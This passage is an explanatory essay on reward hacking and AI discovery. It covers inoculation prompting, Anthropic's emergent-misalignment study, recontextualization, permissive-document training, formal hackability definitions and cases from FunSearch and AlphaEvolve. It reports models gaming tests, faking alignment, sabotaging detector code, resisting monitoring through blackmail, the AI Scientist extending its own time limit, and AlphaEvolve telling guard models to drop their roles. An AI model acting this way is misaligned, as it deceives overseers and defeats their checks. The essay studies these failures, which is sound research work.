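The other objection is that a developer who strictly enforces intent will throw out good solutions along with bad ones. Reflection had this problem even with ordinary answers. The mathematics checker it started from rejected some correct answers because of how the model wrote them. On science questions, judges were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s when the reference answer was 3.5 m/s.

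Tests for computer programs can be too narrow in the same way. Reflection used an "ambiguity judge" to look for tasks whose descriptions allowed several reasonable solutions but whose tests accepted only some of them. Where practical, the judge wrote one of the other solutions and ran it to show that the tests wrongly rejected it.

This safeguard is sensible, but it mostly prevents unfair penalties. Reflection discarded tasks that failed its checks, and it rewrote many science questions until the reference answer was the only correct one. A model trained on such questions has little chance to earn reward for an unexpected answer. That may be acceptable when the aim is to train a reliable problem solver, but it would work poorly for a search like Krenn's, which had no reference answer.

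Krakovna and colleagues' version of the view allows more surprising solutions. They argue that when the task is specified correctly, an agent's ingenuity produces moves like AlphaGo's Move 37. A designer can require a result and leave the method open. Restricting the method too increases the risk of losing something valuable.

Even then, agents sometimes find a surprising strategy. In the food game, Baker and colleagues varied a penalty for hiders who went too close to the walls. With no penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers after about 35 billion samples of experience. With a penalty that began after the head start, they needed about 70 billion. With a penalty throughout the game, they needed about 140 billion and learned a more inventive method, staying near the middle and pushing the seekers into the corner with a long box. But the penalty only restricted where the hiders could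 go, and a rule against pushing the seekers would presumably have prevented this.

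## The view that an exploit is harmless if the model is told it is allowed

Reflection tried to keep hackable tasks out of its training run and gave no reward for the hacks it caught, but a developer with a million tasks will miss some. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and elsewhere argue that a missed exploit need not do much harm. In their view, a model rewarded for something it takes to be forbidden learns to be a rule-breaker and may go on to break other rules. If the developer said beforehand that the exploit was allowed, the model may learn only to follow an unusual instruction.

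Trackmania players already judge conduct this way. They don't consider someone a cheat for slowing the game down to make a tool-assisted run.

*Inoculation prompting* is the method based on this idea. During training, the developer adds a sentence to the prompt that allows the exploit or even asks for it, then removes the sentence before release. The scoring stays the same, and nobody has to work out which attempts were hacks. Developers hope that the released model will stop using the exploit once the permission is gone and, separately, that it won't start misbehaving in unrelated ways, a problem researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

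### Anthropic's experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They first gave a model knowledge of certain hacks, either by training it on synthetic documents that described them or by describing them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a task. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding environments that they knew were vulnerable, chosen from Anthropic's production training.

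The model could use three hacks. Its code could quit before any test could fail, which the grader counted as success. It could return an object that registered as equal to whatever the test compared it with. Or it could add a file that changed how the testing software reported results.

The model learned to hack, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious actors. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

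Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes this model as having a general tendency to misbehave rather than a coherent goal, because its bad behaviour varied between settings. That fits the idea that the model had learned something about what kind of system it was.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried system prompts ranging from forbidding the hacks to requesting them. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reused two of the permissive wordings. In the milder one, they tell the model, "Your only goal is for your solution to pass the grading script successfully," admit that this is an unusual request, and say that the task description is only a guide. In the stronger one, they explain that the training run is partly a test of the environments, ask the model to hack whenever it can, and call this aligned behaviour.

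When the model was told it could hack, it still did so in more than 99% of attempts by the end of training, but its misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. This is the strongest evidence for the view, because changing the prompt removed most of the harm while the environments and hacks stayed the same.

Jose and Stastny found the same effect with a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Models that learned to hack with permission scored about the same on misalignment tests as models that never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny also note that another team, which reproduced Anthropic's experiment with open models, found no measurable benefit from permission. That team's models barely became misaligned on most of the tests, so there was little misalignment for permission to prevent.

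### What a sentence of permission changes

One explanation for these results is that permission makes the exploit less surprising, so training has to change the model less. A simplified model with only two choices, hacking and not hacking, shows how. Let *z* be the model's inclination to hack, and let the probability that it hacks be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

As an invented example, suppose the model hacks 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time under a permissive one. To reach 99% under the ordinary prompt, training has to raise *z* from about −4.6 to 4.6, a change of 9.2. To reach the same rate under the permissive prompt, it has to raise *z* from about 2.2 by only 2.4, about a quarter as much.

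Permission also has a drawback in reinforcement learning, because the permitted model in this example starts learning to hack about nine times as fast. If a hack earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average push on *z* is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 for the model that hacks 1% of the time and 0.09 for the permitted model, which hacks 90% of the time. Supervised training, in which the model copies examples written by someone else, avoids this problem because the developer decides how many hacks the model sees.

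This explanation does not involve rule-breaking. If surprise is all that matters, a sentence that made hacking more likely without making it acceptable should work equally well. The other explanation is that the model draws a conclusion about itself from its own conduct, and that permission changes the conclusion. Similarly, a burglar who opens a locked door has reason to think of himself as a thief, while a locksmith who uses the same skill at the owner's request does not.

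A third possibility is that whatever a model learns may become partly tied to any sentence that is always in its training prompt, whether or not the sentence permits anything. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work that attributes part of the method's effect to this. If so, removing the sentence would also remove some of the useful skills the developer was training for.

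The wording does seem to matter, though. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, to copy programming solutions that were all hacks. With two of the four permissive prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training, presumably because even a hacked solution contains proper code and follows instructions. The paper also tested four instructions unrelated to hacking, which worked much worse, so the benefit can't come entirely from having a fixed sentence in the prompt.

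### Does the hacking stop when the permission does?

Reinforcement learning experiments have produced very different results on this question. *Countdown-Code* (2026) asked models to write an arithmetic expression but also let them tamper with the code that checked it. During training, the researchers added the sentence: "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Two Qwen models then exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of attempts. When the researchers removed the sentence, the hacking almost disappeared.

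*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a much weaker effect on coding tasks. A model trained without any safeguard hacked 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. Models trained with inoculation prompting hacked between 23% and 45% of the time, depending on which of four test prompts they were given. Results varied so much between runs that some of these differences may be due to chance.

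*Steering RL Training* compares permission with other safeguards in the same environment. Its model, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The researchers told the model the name of the function that would test its answers, and it could replace that function by writing its own with the same name. Before training, it tried this in about 0.1% of attempts. After 200 training steps with no safeguard, it hacked the test 79% of the time.

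Permission gave inconsistent protection. Some of the inoculated models rarely hacked after the researchers removed the prompt, while others had learned the hack almost completely. In the most protective prompt, the researchers told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests and then described the loophole. That prompt also did the most damage to the model's ability to solve problems honestly.

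Penalising detected hacks worked better. With a perfect detector, the trained model hacked almost 0% of the time and solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The researchers could build a perfect detector only because they had designed the loophole themselves. But none of the three models trained with a less reliable detector and a penalty learned to hack either. That detector used the model's internal activity and was about 80% accurate during training.

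These results are a problem for anyone who wants to use permission to stop a particular exploit. They have less bearing on Anthropic's main claim, because *Steering RL Training* did not measure whether the models misbehaved in other ways. A model could keep hacking coding tests after release without sabotaging anyone's work, though that would be only a partial success for a customer who needs working code.

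The most protective prompt described the loophole, but a developer can describe only an exploit they already know about, and they could usually patch it instead. A vague permission can cover exploits that nobody has found, where the method would be most useful, but Jose and Stastny cite earlier findings that a specific permission can work better. Anthropic's experiment doesn't establish whether a vague permission works for undiscovered exploits, because its prompts described the hacks to the model.

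### Discouraging the exploit, then permitting it

Ordinary inoculation prompting asks a model to hack and then trains it on the result, so the model produces many more hacks to train on. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids this by using one prompt to generate responses and a different one to train on them.

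The researchers first give the model a task with a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, and the usual flawed scoring rule rewards the model's answers. They then replace the prompt with one that permits the misbehaviour, and train the model as if it had written those answers in response to the new prompt.

Let *y* be an answer, *d* the prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, *a* the prompt that allows it, and π the model's probabilities. Inoculation prompting draws *y* from π(*y* | *a*) and then adjusts π(*y* | *a*) according to the reward. Recontextualization draws *y* from π(*y* | *d*) but still adjusts π(*y* | *a*).

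Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and a hack and an honest solution both earn a reward of 1. In this invented example, a prompt that permits hacking might produce five hacks, one honest solution and two failures. Training reinforces each of the six successes equally, so five-sixths of the reinforcement goes to hacking. A prompt that discourages hacking might produce one hack, three honest solutions and four failures, in which case three-quarters of the reinforcement goes to honest work.

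After the swap, the one hack that got through looks like a response to a request, so training on it is less likely to teach the model to hack when told not to. The three honest solutions look like the work of a model that was allowed to cheat but didn't. The researchers accordingly describe the method as training models "to resist misbehavior even when instructions permit it".

They report that it worked in four settings, even though the scoring rule stayed flawed throughout. It stopped models from learning to satisfy the grading criteria at the expense of good chat answers, to write special cases that passed incorrect tests, to overwrite the function that checked their code, and to flatter users. Overwriting that function is essentially the same loophole as in *Steering RL Training*, where ordinary permission was so unreliable, but the two results come from separate experiments.

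The method has a mathematical drawback. Reinforcement learning normally updates a model using its answers to the same prompt. This method takes answers to one prompt and applies the update to another, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward for either. The method also works only if the discouragement prevents at least some hacks. If the model hacks every time anyway, changing the prompt afterwards leaves only hacks to learn from.

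Recontextualization is also an odd way to cultivate an exploit, because the developer first tries to prevent the exploit and permits it only afterward. A developer who wanted to see what loopholes a model could find would do better to give permission from the start, which at least encourages the model to look for them.

### Permission written into documents

A developer can add a sentence permitting reward hacking to a prompt only in training they control. Somebody else might train the model later, and a capable model might eventually resist attempts to change it. Jose and Stastny therefore tested whether they could give a model a lasting belief that reward hacking is acceptable, so that later training would do no harm even without that sentence.

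Jose and Stastny used AI models to generate about 56,000 documents, or roughly 200 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). The documents described a world in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. One is an imaginary magazine article from 2035 about the boat that circled in the lagoon. In it, researchers come to see such loopholes as valuable information, and the boat ends up as "the best kind of teacher". They mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary ones and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them.

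The model seemed to adopt the belief. It spoke more favourably of reward hacking than the original model did, and it kept this view when another model argued against it over several turns and when the researchers warned it that somebody had just trained it on something false. It also approved more strongly of its own hacks when the researchers showed them to it afterwards.

Jose and Stastny then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made incorrect. An honest solution would usually fail, but a program could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. By the end of training, the models that learned these hacks used them in nearly 100% of attempts.

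The researchers measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from 101 scenarios in which another AI model tried to draw out bad behaviour. The ninth was how often the model tried to stop its company from introducing a monitoring system, with blackmail as one option. The tenth was how often it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would have led the company to expand the AI's role.

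The documents did not prevent the damage and apparently made it worse. Models that had read them before learning to hack scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while models that learned to hack without reading them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Each group had only four or five training runs.

Part of the gap existed before any hacking. The documents alone raised the score on the monitoring scenario from about 0 to about 0.9. The researchers don't fully understand why, and critics have called that type of scenario unrealistic. With that scenario excluded, the original model's score rose from 0.265 to 0.298 when it learned to hack, while the score of the model that had read the documents rose about four times as much, from 0.298 to 0.432. When the model that had read the documents trained on a repaired version of the problems instead, it reached only 0.334, so most of its increase came from hacking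 rather than from further training.

This result is evidence against the idea that permission works only by making hacks less surprising. The documents also made hacking easier to learn, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, yet the harm increased.

It is also a problem for the claim that only the meaning of the exploit matters, because every test of the model's opinions indicated that it thought hacking was fine. Jose and Stastny answer that these opinions were shallow. They think the original training on huge amounts of text had linked reward hacking with bad character, and that 200 million tokens were enough to change what the model said but not to break that link.

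They supported this with a second set of about 19,000 documents, which claimed that AI systems that hack rewards also tend to judge actions by their consequences. The original model did not associate the two. After training on these documents and then learning to hack, the model more often judged actions by their consequences when answering ethical questions. So documents could create a new association that affected later learning, even though they couldn't remove an old one.

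Another possible explanation is that the documents permitted something slightly different from what the model did in training. The imaginary article praises systems that find loopholes and tell people about them, and one of the test questions describes a racing agent that circles for points and then sends its developers a detailed report. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for exploiting the tests without reporting anything. A model could consistently approve of exploits that are reported and disapprove of those that aren't. But this can't be the full explanation, because the model also spoke well of the specific hacks it had used, and Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about those hacks might have worked better.

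Ordinary permission still helped the model that had read 56,000 documents saying that hacking is acceptable, but the milder wording did not help it reliably. It is strange that reading those documents would make permission less effective. Anyone relying on permission should therefore check how the model behaves after it has learned to hack, because the opinion it gives beforehand can be misleading.

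### When a user types the permission

If a model learns to behave badly only when its prompt allows it, a user can bring back the bad behaviour with a similar prompt. Africa and Holmes measured this in three models of around 30 billion parameters. They trained the models on several kinds of bad example, including reckless advice about extreme sports, using a version of inoculation prompting that also mixed in good examples. They then asked the models unrelated questions. When the prompt included the sentence used in training, between 12% and 32% of the answers were misaligned, excluding cases where the comparison would have been uninformative.

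The effect is easier to see in programs that return the expected test answers without solving the problem. After training on such programs without inoculation, the three models wrote them for 87% to 99% of new problems. With inoculation, the rate was about 5%, but it rose to between 76% and 81% when the researchers included the permission in the prompt.

Whether that is alarming depends on the request. A user who asks for a program that games its tests has little reason to object to getting one, and one of the models cheated 97% of the time when asked to, even before this training. It is more worrying if permission to cheat on a test also makes a model give harmful answers to other questions. This effect was small for training on reward hacks. One inoculated model gave misaligned answers 14.7% of the time under the typed permission, compared with 12.0% for the same model before training.

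A user might also trigger the behaviour by accident. Africa and Holmes cite a finding that sentences structured like the training prompt can bring out misalignment even when they mean the opposite. Telling a model not to hack the tests could therefore have some of the same effect as telling it to hack them.

Their solution is to give permission in a word that users can't type. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and use about a thousand pairs of answers, one showing the bad behaviour and one not, to teach the model what the token means. The rest of the model stays fixed at this stage. The token is then the entire permissive prompt during training, and the developer deletes it before release.

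On the main tasks, this method reduced misaligned answers under the typed English sentence to at most 8%. The rate fell from 32% to 0.1% in one case, and from 14.7% to 1.6% for the model trained on reward hacks. The method did not work for flattery or harassment, and one of the three models lost some of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep.

The method also hides the behaviour without erasing it. When Africa and Holmes used an automatic search with access to the models' weights to write the prompt, some of the bad behaviour returned in two of the three models. This matters most for developers who publish the weights, because users who can reach a model only through the company's service can't run this kind of search. They can still try many prompts by hand.

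Permission can also hide an exploit from the people supervising the training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of the software that monitors training for reward hacks. The software reliably caught about 90% of the realistic hacks, but it failed to flag one of the others because an inoculation prompt had described that behaviour as permissible. Not flagging it was reasonable, since the prompt did allow the behaviour, but the developer still needed to know that the environment could be exploited.

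### Permission as an excuse not to patch

Writing a sentence of permission takes almost no effort, while repairing an environment takes an engineer's time. A developer who relies on the permission may stop making repairs.

Anthropic's own practice doesn't support this view. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it used inoculation prompting in its "highest-risk settings", alongside tools for finding mismatches between what a prompt asks for and what gets rewarded. Two months later, it called the method a "backup mitigation" in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It checked environments for hacks before training and fixed many of them. It wrote that the right response to a hack discovered during training is to understand the cause and patch it.

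Qi, Wright and colleagues give similar advice in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, after training a large Claude model on environments they knew were hackable. They recommend attacking the environments to find their weaknesses, monitoring training, and using methods such as inoculation prompting to limit the effects of any exploits these steps miss.

Patching exploits is worthwhile even if permission prevents every kind of wider harm. Once a model hacks a task in all of its attempts, they all earn the same reward, so the model can learn nothing more from the task. The developer meant the task to train programming, but the model learned to quit before the tests run. Thaman's repairs removed most of the exploits and left the honest work intact.

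Permission is therefore best justified as protection against exploits that nobody has found yet, which a developer can't patch and a detector may not recognise. Permission is a much weaker reason to keep a known loophole, unless the developer has some use for the hacks themselves.

The permission may also be false. The milder wording in Anthropic's experiment is accurate, since the reward does depend only on the grading script. The stronger wording, that hacking will help the developers understand their environments better, is true only if somebody studies the hacks. Jose and Stastny point out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document describing the character the company wants the model to have, mentions inoculation prompting. A model trained on that document could learn why developers write such sentences, and it might reasonably stop treating them as true if the developers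 never act on the hacks it finds.

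## Which tests separate a discovery from a cheat

Telling a model that an exploit is allowed can change what it learns from the exploit, but a program that quits before its tests can fail still doesn't work. Somebody has to decide whether a surprising high score is a discovery or a cheat. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that unexpected solutions "lie on a spectrum", with no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

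In their diagram, a solution's place on the spectrum depends on how correctly the designer specified the task. This doesn't help much with a new case, because designers often learn that a specification was wrong only when they see a solution they dislike.

### A definition in symbols

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, tried to make the idea precise. They compare the proxy with a second reward function, the true reward, which measures what the designer actually wants. Let J_proxy(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_true(π) the total true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

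J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, which matches what the owner wants, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both measures. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 2 in true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

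A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is safe. Any switch that raises the proxy adds at least one clean room elsewhere, and the owner loses at most a clean kitchen, so the true reward can't fall.

That holds only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also choose at random. Cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 in true reward. Cleaning just the attic, on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5 on both. The attic policy scores higher than the kitchen policy on the proxy but lower on true reward, so the pair is hackable.

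Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. If the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant and ranks nothing. The reason is that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions discounted. Unless the two rewards rank policies identically, an agent that can adjust these frequencies slightly can always give up a little of one reward for a little of the other.

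Considering only a finite list of policies helps. As long as at least two of them behave differently, there is a safe proxy that differs from the true reward, perhaps by being simpler or coarser. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, nor does considering only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

The theorem is a good reason to distrust the claim that a reward function has no loopholes, but it is much less useful for judging a strange solution. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only evidence is some elaborate behaviour that would score badly on it and do enormous good. They give the example of solving climate change, which an agent is very unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes. The definition also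 classifies pairs of reward functions rather than individual solutions, and nearly all pairs count as hackable, so it can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones within a pair.

### Definitions with a baseline

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that applies to a trained policy. It first requires the proxy to be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward in the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Otherwise, a developer who trained a system on the exact opposite of the true reward could call the result reward hacking. Hacking then occurs if the optimised policy π does worse than the reference policy on the true reward:

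J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref)

Suppose a boat trained to imitate people finishes 60% of its races. Under this definition, the boat is hacking if further training on points lowers that rate to 40%, but not if the training raises it to 70%, however oddly the boat drives. Most people would agree with both verdicts, but they depend on the baseline. Compared with a reference boat that finishes 20% of its races, the boat that finishes 40% is an improvement, so it isn't hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

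*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) is stricter in another way. It counts a sound process as part of the true reward, so a model that reaches the right answer through a loophole has still hacked the task. This standard makes sense for homework, but less so in a search for a mathematical object, which is equally valid however someone found it.

All these definitions take the true reward as given. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* calls it "often unavailable", and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a setting where it is hidden. A hidden reward is a practical difficulty, since someone could presumably work it out with enough time. Disagreement among the people involved about what the true reward is poses a deeper problem.

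Whether box surfing counts as progress or reward hacking can depend on how the hide-and-seek researchers weight what they value. Suppose they give novelty a weight of *w* and physical plausibility a weight of 1 − *w*. In this invented example, surfing scores 1 for novelty and 0 for plausibility, while climbing a ramp scores 0.4 and 1. If *w* is 0.8, surfing is worth 0.8 and climbing 0.52, so switching from climbing to surfing is progress. If *w* is 0.5, surfing is worth 0.5 and climbing 0.7, so the same switch is reward hacking. The definition works correctly in both cases, but it doesn't determine which weight the researchers should use.

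### Two outputs of FunSearch

It is easy to tell a discovery from a cheat in some parts of mathematics, where nobody disputes the true reward. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. A language model wrote short functions that gave every point a priority. An ordinary program used these priorities to build a set, and an evaluator checked that the set was valid and measured its size. The language model then rewrote the better functions.

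The search found larger cap sets than any previously known. Because it produced readable code, the researchers could study how the code worked. They told Dharna and colleagues that one high-scoring function depended on each coordinate's position only through the position's remainder after division by 4, so it gave the same priority to points that differed only by certain rotations of their coordinates. The researchers confirmed that the resulting set had the same symmetry and restricted the search to symmetric sets. This smaller search led to the largest improvement in the cap set lower bound in 20 years.

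FunSearch also produced cheats. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, listed programs that changed their own inputs, returned the wrong type of number, or returned a list of identical vectors that the scoring code couldn't handle properly. One program altered the stored reference answer the evaluator compared results against, which made the answer easier to match.

The symmetric function and the altered answer came from the same loop of rewriting and scoring, and both scored well. But anyone can check a record cap set on another computer without knowing about FunSearch, while the altered answer is worthless outside the machine where it was made. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses the term "generator-verifier gap" for problems like the cap set problem, where finding a solution is hard but checking one is simple. Few tasks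 outside mathematics have such a wide gap.

### Strange functions and gullible guards

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported that AlphaEvolve helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

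In the first of the 67 problems that Georgiev's team attempted, they wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total size. Mathematicians had already proved that this relative overlap could not exceed 0.411. The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the overlap by adding up the function's values at many separate points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited this estimate and got an impossibly high score. For example, a computer that samples a function every 0.01 may treat a spike 0.001 wide as though it were ten times wider.

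But an irregular function can also be a valid discovery. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve raised the best known bound from about 0.902 to 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 flat steps, which was so irregular that the team found it difficult to plot. The result is sound because a computer can calculate the overlap of such steps exactly, with nothing missed between sample points. Rejecting functions because they looked bizarre would have excluded this record as well as the cheat.

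A logic puzzle played with language models produced a more ambiguous result. Three guards stand before doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when asked about the prize behind one particular door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. AlphaEvolve wrote the questions, cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

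Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that logically guarantees $110, but it earned only $83 on average because its convoluted questions confused the models playing the guards. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later versions manipulated the models instead of relying on the logic, and one that told the guards to drop their roles earned the full $110, which was $27 more than the correct solution had earned with its original wording.

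It is surely fair to ask a guard to listen carefully, but not to tell it that its rules no longer apply. One version between these extremes asked a guard to answer as though it were the honest one. It earned $98 and could be seen as either a clever question or a trick. These cases illustrate Krakovna and colleagues' spectrum, and people who judge such cases use several rougher tests.

### Do the written rules allow it?

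A developer can write rules before anyone knows what the system will do, and settling a dispute about them doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. Rules work very well in the clearest cases. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes one such case, ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents a written specification and tests that contradict it. An agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule, so a perfect score proves that the agent cheated.

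But most exploits occur where nobody wrote a rule. In one StarCraft II experiment, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including the shields, which one type of unit can regrow. The agents learned to leave these units alive when they could have killed them, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. This was legal, since StarCraft doesn't require players to win quickly, but the behavior was useless.

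### Would the designer endorse it once informed?

When the rules don't cover an exploit, we can ask what the designer would think of it after a full explanation. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, mathematicians wanted a measure of a geometric shape's complexity that would improve at every step of a procedure for simplifying the shape. Some early candidates were cheats because they relied on signals that only track time, such as the number of certain objects the procedure had created so far. That number changes steadily whether or not the shape is getting simpler. Nobody had prohibited such signals, but the mathematicians could reject them without a rule once they understood them.

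This test also allows good surprises, such as Mario Krenn's ten-dimensional state, but it works less well if the system can influence the person endorsing the result. The traffic system that Krakovna and colleagues imagine could satisfy its users by giving them good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The users might be equally satisfied either way and, if asked, might sincerely endorse the result. One would have to find out what they would have wanted without the nudging, which is much harder.

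### Does it survive a repair or the real world?

We can test a solution by running it again under better conditions, without having to agree on what people want. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) improved a bound on how quickly computers can multiply large matrices. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers then converted the solution to fractions, recalculated everything exactly, and replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction. This ruled out rounding error as the source of the improvement.

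Testing a policy outside the environment it trained in also exposes failures. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the shooting game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, and even put out fireballs as they began to form. The real game has no such weakness, so a policy that depends on it fails there.

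A valid solution can also fail because the second check is too crude. AlphaEvolve found a way to carry an unusually large "sofa" round two bends in a three-dimensional corridor. The best earlier design had an estimated volume of 1.7699. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) reran the original certification, which divides the space into small cubes and counts only those that never leave the corridor. With tight limits on each movement, it certified a volume of about 1.818 using cubes 0.002 wide, but only 1.7595 using cubes 0.005 wide. The second figure is below the earlier design's estimated volume, so the coarser check would have missed a real record.

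This test has two more basic counterexamples. The controller that strained the tokamak worked on the real machine, but the physicists still didn't want it. The Trackmania neo-slide might disappear if the developer changed the physics, but players still regard it as a skill. The test measures how widely a solution works, but people sometimes want a solution that works in only one game.

### Does it act on the task or on the evaluator?

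A score is evidence of success only if it depends on how well the system did the task. This condition failed in one run of a system called ACES. One language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required, with the aim of collecting puzzles for every combination of skills. The run began with only three puzzles, and the first model started adding comments that described simple scripts as needing advanced skills. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, so the collection appeared to fill up with sophisticated puzzles, even though the comments had changed only the labels. When the developers hid the comments from the second model, it had to label the puzzles from the code alone.

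The FunSearch program that altered the reference answer fails this test even more clearly. In cases like these, a higher score doesn't mean that the system found a better exploit of the task, because the score no longer depends on the task.

The boundary between the task and the evaluator isn't always clear. Skalse and colleagues call the distinction between tampering with a reward and gaming it "somewhat imprecise", since a designer could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour, provided the environment records its effects. In AlphaEvolve's puzzle, the player was supposed to question the guards, but the guards' answers also determined the score. In tasks like negotiation or teaching, the task itself is to change what another person thinks.

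A strategy can also pass this test and still be poor. The StarCraft agents that waited for shields to recover did real damage to enemy units, and the scoring code counted it correctly.

### Was it disclosed or permitted?

Cheating in ordinary life usually involves hiding something, just as the Trackmania players hid that they had slowed down the game. Software can conceal an exploit without intending to. A neural network called CycleGAN learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. A plain map has too little detail to reconstruct a photograph, so the network hid the missing detail in the map, in a pattern too faint for people to see. For example, the map showed a white roof with black dots as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

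Whether a behaviour counts as cheating can depend on whether it was permitted. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* includes prompts that encourage hacking, prompts that condemn it, one that tells the model to solve problems normally, and a neutral one that describes the same hacks as things language models have been seen to do. A model that wrote the same code each time would be following instructions under an encouraging prompt and breaking them under a condemning one. Under the neutral prompt, a reviewer would need some other test.

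However, a bad solution is still bad when it is reported honestly. The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own machine learning experiments, once reached its two-hour time limit. Instead of making the experiment faster, it edited its code to allow four hours. The change was in plain view and the researchers spotted it easily, but it still bypassed a limit they had set for a reason.

Concealment is also sometimes part of the task. Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, said that when Cicero was about to turn on an ally, it often sent no message. Afterwards, it sometimes apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. Staying silent was ordinary good play. Diplomacy also allows false apologies like these, but the developers had tried to keep Cicero honest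 by designing it to send messages that matched its plans.

### Who bears the costs?

Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. The universities presumably broke no rule of the rating system, and their administrators endorsed the strategy. The problem is easiest to see from the position of the rejected applicants.

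Asking who loses from a trick explains why people laugh at it in a simulator and forbid it on a real machine. This test also covers people who had no part in designing the task, whom the other tests largely leave out. But a trick can be cheating even if nobody loses from it. The FunSearch program that altered the reference answer hurt nobody, except perhaps by wasting the researchers' time. Losses don't always count against a solution either, since Move 37 helped defeat Lee Sedol in a game that he had agreed to play. The test therefore has to account for which losses people have accepted.

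### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the six tests to eight familiar cases and to FunSearch's altered answer. "Yes" always counts in favour of the solution. A dash means nobody gave permission and the system had no way to report what it was doing.

| Case | Rules allow it | Informed designer endorses it | Survives a repair or reality | Leaves the evaluator alone | Permitted or disclosed | Costs only those who accepted them |
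|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes |
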